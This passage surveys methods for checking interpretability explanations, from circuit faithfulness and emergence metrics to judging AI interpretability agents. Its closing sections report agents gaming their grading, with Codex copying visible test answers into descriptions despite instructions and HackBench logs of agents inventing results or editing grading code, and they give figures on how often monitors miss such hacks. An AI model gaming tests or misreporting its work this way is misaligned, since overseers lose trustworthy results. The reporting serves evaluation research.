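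The reason to restrict the maps is that a simple map leaves more of the computation to the network. DAS allows only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not compute much from them. In the Pythia experiment, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability during training. But linear maps miss information stored non-linearly, as it is in some networks. They also sometimes scored higher than the model, and the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found were linear. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for how complex a map may be, and advise deciding case by case.

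Testing the map on new data is another defence. When the test prompts contained names that the map had not seen in training, its accuracy was low, so it had partly memorised the names. The same problem could affect results from the 2025 competition, where non-linear methods substantially improved scores for locating variables. To show that such gains reflect the model and not the map, researchers would need to run the same method on a random network and on unfamiliar names.

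### Several circuits that all pass

Even with strict criteria and no complex maps, more than one account may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit allowed several consistent interpretations of its neurons.

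The team also started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. There is more than one way to compute XOR, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The team tested two algorithms, and each matched the network in several places with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. These accounts conflict because they differ on what the network computes internally or where it does so.

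Networks this small may not be representative, and nobody can list every circuit in a large language model. But larger models have more room for alternative circuits, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small show that they contain redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour, and recommends more targeted interventions to tell accounts apart. If the model contains two mechanisms, the right account includes both, and the completeness test checks whether an account does so.

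Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several accounts, as long as each predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. That may be enough for someone who wants to change the model's answers, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model reached an answer for an acceptable reason, because two accounts can predict the same answers and give different reasons for them.

### Keeping the test informative after a search

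Researchers should choose the test before they search for a circuit. Which ablation to use depends on the claim being tested. If the claim concerns only the choice between two names, the replacement activations should come from similar prompts with other names. If it includes the decision to produce a name, they should come from prompts in which no name follows. Researchers should also decide beforehand how complex the maps may be and what score counts as passing.

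Researchers should then run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights, as with feature labels. They should also compare the circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits of the same size. The final test should use prompts that were not used in the search, with new names and sentence patterns, and researchers should report the spread of scores and the worst cases as well as the average. Someone other than the account's author should also look for the component removals that count most against the account, since the IOI circuit looked complete under random removals.

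The account should also predict a result that the search didn't optimise for. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. The team acknowledged that people could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, so it doesn't confirm the details. It would be more informative to test a case where two accounts that passed the earlier checks predict different results.

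## Checking an account of how a capability emerged

Even if a circuit passes every test in a finished model, researchers may still not know why the model has it. An account of how a capability emerged makes a claim about the model's training, for example that the model became able to continue repeated text because two kinds of attention head formed. Researchers can check such a claim against checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and new training runs. They first need to confirm that the capability appeared suddenly, because a test can make steady progress look sudden.

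### Whether there is a jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Researchers also use the word for an ability that is absent early in a training run and present later.

Suppose a task has answers ten tokens long, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets credit with probability $p^{10}$.

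| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The model improves by the same amount in each row, but exact match rises more than fivefold. A small test set makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets half the tokens right produces a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts, so on 100 questions it will usually score zero and seem to lack the ability completely.

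In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the choice of metric explains many published cases of apparently sudden emergence. They tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. As model size increased, accuracy on whole answers jumped, but the number of token edits needed to correct each answer fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics, exact match and one that gave full credit whenever the right option had the highest probability. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a suitable metric. They did not claim that every reported jump is an illusion.

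Smooth metrics can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 reply, points out that a metric for multiple-choice questions should measure whether the model can tell right options from wrong ones. The Brier score, which Schaeffer's team used, adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, each equally likely to be right, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model uses the question. Gradual improvement of this kind could hide a later, sudden change in whether a model understands the questions.

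The reply also found that some abilities appear only once a model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, falls below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that the reply's researchers proposed defining emergence by this loss instead of by model size. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that performance on several tasks, including modular arithmetic, still jumps under a different metric, so the choice of metric explains some jumps but not all. A jump is worth explaining if it also appears in a continuous metric that rewards telling right answers from wrong ones.

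Luck can also create a jump between model sizes. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task that required repeating a sequence, all ten models succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. Among models of the same size, the ability appeared at very different times. If a small model learns a task in 40% of runs and a large one in all of them, someone who trains one model of each size has a 60% chance of seeing only the large one succeed, even though scale only made success more likely.

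### Grokking and progress measures

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early but gets new examples right only much later, often suddenly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network soon got the right answers for the 30% of possible pairs it was trained on, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

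The network had learned to treat addition as rotation. It represents each number as a point on a circle, adds the angles for $a$ and $b$, and compares the result with the angle for each possible answer $c$. It does this at several speeds of rotation, or frequencies, $w_k=2\pi k/113$. It combines the inputs with identities such as

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

and the logit for each answer is approximately

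$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum at the right answer. With one frequency, some wrong answer would come very close, but a wrong answer that nearly matches at one frequency usually fails at the others. This network used five frequencies. The formula accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits, and removing everything else from the logits reduced the loss by 70%.

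The researchers then used the algorithm to define two progress measures, which track how far a mechanism has developed before the behaviour changes. *Restricted loss* is the network's error calculated from only the five frequencies in its logits. *Excluded loss* is its error on the training pairs after those five frequencies are removed. Removing them should do little harm if the network has memorised the answers, but a lot if it relies on the circular algorithm.

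| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The algorithm therefore developed gradually over thousands of epochs while test performance hardly changed. The sudden improvement came when the network discarded its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which keeps pushing the weights towards zero during training and so favours the solution with smaller weights. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and it did not happen without weight decay or any other form of regularisation. These results came from changing the training itself, so they are better evidence of a cause than the curves.

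The same idea has led to successful predictions. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 study that treated grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. The researchers predicted, and then observed, that a network could lose its ability to generalise, or generalise only partly, when the amount of training data gave the general circuit too little advantage.

Both progress measures are less useful as a warning, because they depend on knowing which five frequencies the finished network will use. The sparsity of the weights in terms of frequencies can be measured without this information, but it rose sharply only during cleanup, when test performance was already improving. The best measure also depends on the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that sparsity tracks grokking well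 for modular addition, but that whether sines or cosines dominate is a better measure for multiplication. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would happen.

### Clocks and pizzas

An account of one network may not apply to another that learned the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two small transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and seemed to use the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. The other had fixed, uniform attention, which made it harder to multiply its inputs. It seemed to average the two points on the circle, rather than add their angles, and work out which slice of the disc the average fell in, so they call this algorithm the Pizza.

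The two algorithms predict different logits at each frequency $w$:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos(w(a+b-c))\qquad \text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor lowers the Pizza's confidence when the two inputs lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre, where the slices meet. When the team isolated one circle at a time in the network with uniform attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed good enough.

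Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are different algorithms. They trained hundreds of networks and studied neurons with the same frequency as a group instead of one by one. The first layer of neurons arranged the inputs in nearly the same disc in both kinds of transformer, including the original networks Zhong's team had published. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

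One study mainly measured the outputs, and the other mainly measured the geometry of the neurons. Their measurements can be consistent even if they differ on whether to count one algorithm or two, so an account of emergence should state which differences between networks it treats as important. Random variation also matters at a finer level. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage.

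### Two explanations of the same network

Modular addition is one example of a group operation. Another is combining shuffles. The network is given two of the 120 ways to reorder five cards and has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the rotation idea to such tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality*. In their account, the network represents each shuffle $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. It computes $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$ and gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, which is highest when $c=ab$. Such a system of matrices is called a representation, and a group has several basic ones. In the network they studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of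 the variance in the logits, and removing the rest did not increase the loss. Other networks used different representations or learned them in a different order, so an account of when one network acquired each part may not hold for another.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that respond to simple facts about a shuffle. Some respond to whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps. Others add one number from each input, and the total is zero exactly when the combined shuffle puts a particular card in a particular place. Enough of these facts identify the answer, so the network doesn't need to multiply matrices. A set of shuffles that share such a fact is called a coset.

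Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. The two representations in Chughtai's network were "sign", which records whether a shuffle is odd or even, and "standard". Any quantity that depends only on where one card ends up is a constant plus a part that lies in the standard representation. A network built only from odd-or-even neurons and card-in-place neurons would therefore show the same two representations in its weights, and removing them would damage it just as badly. To tell the accounts apart, researchers must examine how individual neurons combine the inputs. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation, even in such a simple setting.

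### Making an explanation prove something

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that connects the two accounts. In their account, the neurons use sets of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange among themselves, so both the representations and the cosets are visible. They compared their explanation with the earlier ones by the accuracy each could guarantee. This method, called compact proofs, comes from 2024 work by Jason Gross and colleagues on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers.

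The most direct way to prove that a network is accurate is to run it on every input. For the shuffles this means 14,400 pairs, and it requires no explanation at all. A compact proof has to reach its guarantee with less computation, using the explanation to cover many inputs at once. One way is to split the logits into a part $g$ that the explanation describes and a remainder $r$. If $c^*$ is the right answer, the network is correct when, for every wrong answer $c$,

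$$g_{c^*}-g_c>r_c-r_{c^*}$$

Suppose the explanation implies that the lead is at least 6 for a large family of inputs, and a calculation from the weights shows that the remainder is never more than 2. The lead then always exceeds the remainder, so the network must be right on the whole family, and nobody has to run it on each input. If the explanation is wrong about the weights, the calculation will give a smaller lead or a larger remainder, and the proof will cover fewer inputs. The proved accuracy is the share of inputs that the proof covers.

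Persuasive wording can't raise the guarantee, because a program calculates it from the weights and no scorer reads the wording. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, but a false explanation produces a weak guarantee, possibly zero. Someone could game this check by checking nearly every input separately and calling the result an explanation, so researchers have to report the amount of computation alongside the guarantee.

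Wu and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for many of their networks from their own explanation, but none from the two earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that their explanation describes more of the network. It doesn't prove that the earlier explanations are false, because a weak guarantee may also mean that nobody has found the right proof.

The method has been practical only for small networks because a proof has to allow for the worst case at every step. If the largest possible error doubled in each layer, it would be over a thousand times as large after ten layers, and the guarantee would be worthless even if the errors nearly always cancelled out in practice. The proof also covers only one set of weights. Researchers could repeat it at successive checkpoints to show when a mechanism became good enough to guarantee a given accuracy, but they would still need other evidence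 of why it formed.

### Induction heads

The best-known account of emergence in language models concerns induction heads. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model with these heads predicts C. One attention head records which token came before each position. An induction head then finds where the current token occurred earlier and copies the token that followed.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2022 study of these heads by a team at Anthropic led by Catherine Olsson. The heads formed in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models suddenly became better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to improve predictions. The team measured this as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, which becomes more negative as the model uses the extra text better.

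To test whether induction heads caused the improvement in in-context learning or only appeared at the same time, Olsson's team changed how the circuit could form. Removing a head from the finished model would have shown only that the model uses it now. The circuit normally needs two layers, because one head uses the output of another. The team modified the attention calculation so that information about the previous token was already available, which made the circuit possible in one layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning that they otherwise never acquired, and in deeper models the improvement came earlier. Neither result would be expected if induction heads were merely a side effect of the improvement.

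Later work has complicated the account. In controlled experiments, many heads develop this behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produces a sharp jump. In some artificial tasks, in-context learning appears and later fades as the network stores the answers in its weights. Some induction heads in language models also turn into another kind of head, which then does much of the learning from examples. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models throughout training, still counts induction heads as a success because researchers followed the link between these heads and in-context learning across training and in different settings. It adds that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it exists in a larger GPT-2, in a run with another random seed, or earlier in training.

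Baherwani and colleagues tested a similar account in Pythia by transplanting attention patterns between checkpoints. For each task, they took the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the one before it. They ran the earlier checkpoint but made some of its heads attend to the same tokens as in the later one. Doing this for the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the gain in the probability of the right answer. The earlier checkpoint apparently already had the rest of what it needed. The result would be stronger if the selected heads also worked on prompts that weren't used to choose them.

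The team then tried a training-time version on an artificial task where they knew the correct attention pattern. When they biased the network towards that pattern from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once, without the long plateaus it otherwise showed. In another study, cited by Barez and colleagues, suppressing a language model's attention to grammatical relations delayed the grammatical ability that normally follows it.

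### Persona features

Some abilities and behaviours emerge during later training. In emergent misalignment, developers fine-tune a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, and it starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The researchers used an SAE to compare activations before and after fine-tuning, and found several features that correspond to misaligned personas. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature.

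Steering the original model to strengthen the feature produced misaligned answers, and weakening the feature in misaligned models made them behave better. This is much stronger evidence than the change in activations alone, because fine-tuning changes many features. But the steering was done on finished models, so it shows that the feature can control the behaviour, not that the feature's strengthening during fine-tuning caused it. Some other change during fine-tuning might have caused both the stronger feature and the misalignment, and steering might be a separate way to produce the same behaviour.

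Experiments with persona vectors come closer to testing the cause. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, which a program finds from a written description of the trait. Barez and colleagues report that steering along these vectors during fine-tuning limited how much of the trait the model acquired. Comparing training data with a vector before fine-tuning also predicted which data would induce the trait. Both the intervention and the prediction support the general idea that such directions matter in acquiring a trait, but they don't confirm that OpenAI's particular feature was the cause in its models.

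### Why something always fits the jump

So much changes inside a model during training that anyone looking for the cause of a sudden new ability will find something that changed at the same time. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features and each becomes active at a random one of 150 checkpoints. About 67 will become active at the same checkpoint as the new ability, even if none is related to it. The problem is worse in real models because changes cluster. For example, several kinds of attention head can specialise in the same short window. A language model asked to explain how the ability emerged can then write a plausible story about any of the matching features.

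Researchers have automated parts of the search. Barez and colleagues describe POLCA, a 2026 method that groups training examples whose losses change in similar ways, revealing abilities that a model learns abruptly while its average loss falls smoothly. Another method ranks attention heads by how their complexity changes during training, so researchers don't have to name the type of head in advance. These tools help find jumps and possible mechanisms, but they also increase the number of possible matches. An automated account therefore needs more testing than one that researchers proposed before they looked.

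New training runs eliminate many coincidences. In the invented example, fewer than one of the 10,000 features, on average, would match the ability's timing by chance in two independent runs. The random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found helps, because a mechanism that causes an ability should appear earlier in runs where the ability appears earlier. Features can be hard to match between runs, or even between checkpoints, because the same concept may have a different direction in each. Researchers therefore need to fix the matching rule before they compare the dates, so that they can't choose whichever match agrees best.

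Two mechanisms that need the same earlier skill may appear together in every training run even if only one of them produces the ability, so repeating the run can't rule out a common cause. To separate them, researchers can start several runs from the same checkpoint and change one factor in each. If the account is right, the ability should appear later when the proposed mechanism is blocked and sooner when it is supplied early. Blocking an unrelated mechanism of similar size is a useful control, since any disruption might slow learning.

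Researchers can also write down a forecast before the jump. They would use earlier runs to choose the internal measure and the threshold that signals an approaching ability, then, while the model in a new run still fails the test, predict when the ability will appear. Barez and colleagues found that nearly all evidence for early warnings is retrospective, because researchers first studied the finished mechanism and then traced it back through saved checkpoints. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) proposes a formula for predicting, while scores are still flat, when an ability will appear, and published forecasts could test this kind of claim.

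Correctly predicting when a capability will emerge is not enough to confirm a mechanism, because behaviour alone can sometimes predict emergence. For example, researchers can fine-tune small models on a task and measure how much sooner the ability appears with different amounts of data. They can then predict whether the ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computation, without any account of the models' internals. An internal measure supports a mechanistic account only if it predicts emergence better than such behavioural methods, or better than the training loss.

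## Judging an investigation run by an AI agent

In most of the work described so far, people or fixed programs chose the evidence, and a language model only interpreted it. An interpretability agent also chooses the experiments. It proposes several hypotheses, picks an experiment that might distinguish between them, reads the result, revises the hypotheses and, after some rounds, writes a conclusion. An agent studying the French-city feature might start with "mentions of French cities", try a sentence about Baton Rouge, see a strong activation and switch to "capitalised words that look French". An agent that tried only Lyon and Marseille would keep the wrong label and could report that every experiment had confirmed it. Someone checking an agent's work therefore has to judge which experiments it ran, whether it read the results correctly, and whether its conclusion came from them.

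An early example is MAIA, the "multimodal automated interpretability agent" that Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues presented in 2024. It designed its own experiments and used the results to refine its hypotheses.

### Repeating published research

An obvious test is to have an agent redo an analysis that experts have already published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. It used six circuits with published analyses, including the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and one that keeps track of which object is in which box. The circuits had between 8 and 64 components. The agent was given the components and had to work out what each one did.

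For each component, the agent started with 20 prompts for the task and some precomputed results. In every round it interpreted the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and requested new experiments. It could patch activations, see which tokens an attention head attended to, and use the logit lens, which converts an activation partway through the model into probabilities for the next token. It could also write its own prompts. For example, it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to find out whether an IOI head responded only to giving. After investigating all the components, Claude grouped those that seemed to share a function.

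The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. GPT-5 then judged the agent's descriptions by matching each one to one of the experts' descriptions for the same circuit. The score was the share of correct matches. This test is easier than it sounds, because one circuit had only two expert descriptions to choose from, so random matching there would be right half the time.

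The agent looked competitive with the experts, though it rarely matched them perfectly. But a much simpler system did about as well. In that system, Claude was given the results of a fixed set of experiments and wrote its description in one pass, without running any tests of its own. Haklay and colleagues still see the agent's ability to test its ideas as an advantage that the scores don't reflect. They may be right, but the scores don't show that the additional experiments made the descriptions more accurate.

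### Why agreement with the experts can mislead

The experts' answers are sometimes wrong or incomplete. The published analysis of a circuit in Pythia-160M called one head a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the published analysis.

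Agents may also know the answer in advance. When asked about the IOI circuit, Claude listed its heads by layer and number and described each group's function without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude's prior knowledge was not obvious from its ordinary work, because it never mentioned recognising the task, usually avoided the paper's terminology, and still made errors in its descriptions. An imperfect score therefore does not prove that an agent worked out the answer itself.

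Even a model that doesn't remember a paper can guess its findings. Claude proposed roughly the right algorithm for the box-tracking task without running anything. Researchers have published detailed analyses of only a few simple tasks, and the components they describe tend to have one of a few familiar roles, such as copying a name or finding a repeated word, so a guess from among those roles has a good chance of matching the published findings.

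To separate memory from evidence, the team mixed noise into the experimental results for the IOI task. If $\alpha$ is the share of noise, the agent saw

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{original result}+\alpha\times\text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy fell substantially for both systems when $\alpha$ was above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain their performance. Below 0.7 it hardly changed, either because the real pattern was still visible through the noise or because the systems filled in what was missing from memory. A sharper test would replace a famous head's results with those of a different head while keeping the famous head's name. An agent that relied on memory would then describe the famous head instead of the one that produced the results.

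### Swapping parts that supposedly share a function

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. A head's weights have two parts, one that determines which tokens it attends to (KQ) and one that determines what information it passes on (OV). The test swaps each part separately and measures how much the model's predictions change:

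$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions before and after the swap. A good grouping puts heads that are a small distance apart in the same group. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the others in its group, and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. The average over all heads lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

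| Average silhouette score | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random groups on every task, and the experts beat both systems on all but one. In four of the five tasks, groupings that scored better also tended to agree more with the experts'. In the fifth, the Pythia IOI circuit, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

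The test checks only the grouping. If the agent put all the name movers together but described them as heads that count commas, it would still get full marks. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also seem interchangeable, whatever they do. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept and suggest using the score to choose the best of several runs, which brings back the problem of selecting on a score. On the acronym task, the agent's best run scored 0.30, above the experts' 0.16, but its runs averaged about zero.

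### Searching for a feature among 131,072

Memorised papers are less of a problem if the answer is a number that an agent has little chance of guessing. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and asked them to find the feature that best represents it in a 131,072-feature SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The 20 concepts included several languages, tax filings and drug dosages. An agent could submit up to 64 texts at a time and see which features were active on them, or how active particular features were. It had no internet access and had to choose one feature.

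The benchmark compares that feature with one chosen by experts, using test texts that the agent never saw. Some of them are deliberately confusing, such as English text about the Portuguese language. There are three scores:

$$\text{Rank}=100\cdot\frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f+r_{\text{exp}}}$$

$$\text{Activation}=100\cdot\max(0,\;2\,\text{AUROC}-1)$$

$$\text{Steering}=100\cdot\max\left(0,\;\frac{T_f-\max(T_{\text{base}},T_{\text{random}})}{4}\right)$$

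For the first, a program ranks all features by how active they are on texts about the concept. The average rank is $r_f$ for the agent's feature and $r_{\text{exp}}$ for the experts'. If $r_f$ is 30 and $r_{\text{exp}}$ is 10, the score is 50. For the second, AUROC is the chance that the feature is more active on a text about the concept than on one of the other texts. For the third, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the model's answers express the concept. $T_f$ is the average rating when the feature steers the model, $T_{\text{base}}$ is the average without steering, and $T_{\text{random}}$ is the average when a random direction of the same length steers the model.

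Tan and colleagues tested ten agents, with three full runs each. These are the experts' scores and those of five agents:

| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
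| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The ranking at the top means little, because the leading averages differ by less than a point and vary by up to about two points between runs. In steering, the best agent scored 31.5 against the experts' 57.8, even though the agents' features distinguished the right texts almost as well as the experts' did.

The study's design may explain part of this gap. The agents could measure activations but could not try steering before they submitted a feature, and some of the experts' features came from a public list of features recommended for steering. As with labels, an agent should test a feature's effects before reporting them. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often designed sensible comparisons but then misread the measurements, an error that is easy to miss in a well-written conclusion.

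### When agents optimise the explanation test

An agent can also look for weaknesses in the test that grades it. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, invent new kinds of statistical model for tables of data. These models are much simpler than neural networks, but the scoring resembles simulation scoring. Each model prints a description of itself. GPT-4o reads only the description and answers questions such as what the model would predict for a certain input. The interpretability score is the share of questions GPT-4o answers correctly. The agents tried to improve both this score and the models' predictive accuracy, typically over 50 to 200 rounds.

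The agents could see the results of 43 tests, while the researchers held back another 157. The researchers told the agents in the prompt not to write the answers into the descriptions, but some did so anyway, most noticeably Codex at its highest effort setting. These descriptions scored well on the 43 visible tests and much worse on the other 157. When the researchers read the descriptions, they often found answers to the visible tests, which had raised the score without making the model any easier to understand.

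Most of the 467 models did not show this pattern. One of Claude Code's models passed 71% of the held-out tests, compared with 17% for the most accurate existing method, and predicted nearly as accurately as that method. Singh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the visible and held-out scores across 228 models, but only after removing the suspicious ones. The correlation therefore describes how well the visible score works when there is no cheating, and is little help in deciding how far to trust a new model's score.

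The held-out tests could also miss a subtler problem, which is that some models print a simplified formula but use a more complicated one for their predictions. The simple formula is easier for a language model to use, and the answers it gives may be close enough to pass. Some tests took the right answer from the rule that generated the data rather than from the fitted model, so a description could pass by being right about the data. Singh and colleagues suggest hiding the test questions from the agent. That would prevent copying, but an agent that still sees its score after every round can adapt to the test without seeing the questions.

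### Whether a monitor would notice

If people can't read every log, another language model could check the logs for cheating. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, which measures how well this works. It contains 169 logs from agents doing machine-learning research, and every log includes some form of reward hacking, such as inventing results, changing the grading code, training on test data or leaving out unfavourable results. An interpretability agent could leave out unfavourable results by trying several kinds of ablation and reporting only the one with the highest faithfulness score.

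The monitor reads the whole log and has to name the commands that belong to a hack. The median log has 264 commands and over a million characters, but only one command that is part of a hack. In 41 of the logs, the agent cheated by itself. For the other 128, a language model inserted a hack into an honest log and adjusted the later output to match.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
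| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 73% | 65% |
| Muse Wonder | 68% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 69% | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37% | 33% | 32% |

The best monitor missed over a quarter of the hacking commands in an average log, and about 30% of the commands it flagged were not hacks. Its performance in ordinary use could be better or worse. Because every log contains a hack, the benchmark can't be used to measure how often a monitor would flag an agent that didn't cheat. The benchmark may also lack the natural hacks that are hardest to spot, because GPT-5.6 Sol selected the candidates that people then checked. Nobody has shown that the results apply to interpretability research, where cheating may consist of a biased choice of prompts instead of a suspicious command.

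Li and colleagues found that agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. Such instructions seem to help, but the copied answers in Singh and colleagues' experiment show that they are not enough.

### Does each neuron have one main job?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* drew attention to this kind of research with a much larger claim. It argued that most neurons in modern language models track one main concept. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, started OpenAI's neuron-labelling project in 2023. He now rejects the usual view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If he is right, researchers could often study neurons directly, without first training an SAE. He also proposes that agents test explanations by running experiments on a large scale.

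In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles.) He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, the subject of the 2023 project. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he used modern AI tools to find one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

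The claim has passed some checks. The random sample rules out his having picked only the clearest neurons, and with 500 neurons the sampling error on 70% is only about four percentage points. Some individual explanations also make predictions that could have failed. Researchers long cited one neuron in an image model as a mixture of unrelated things because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

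His strongest evidence comes from retraining that image model. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. This supports his view that poor architecture caused much of the confusion in that model, but it is weaker evidence about language models.

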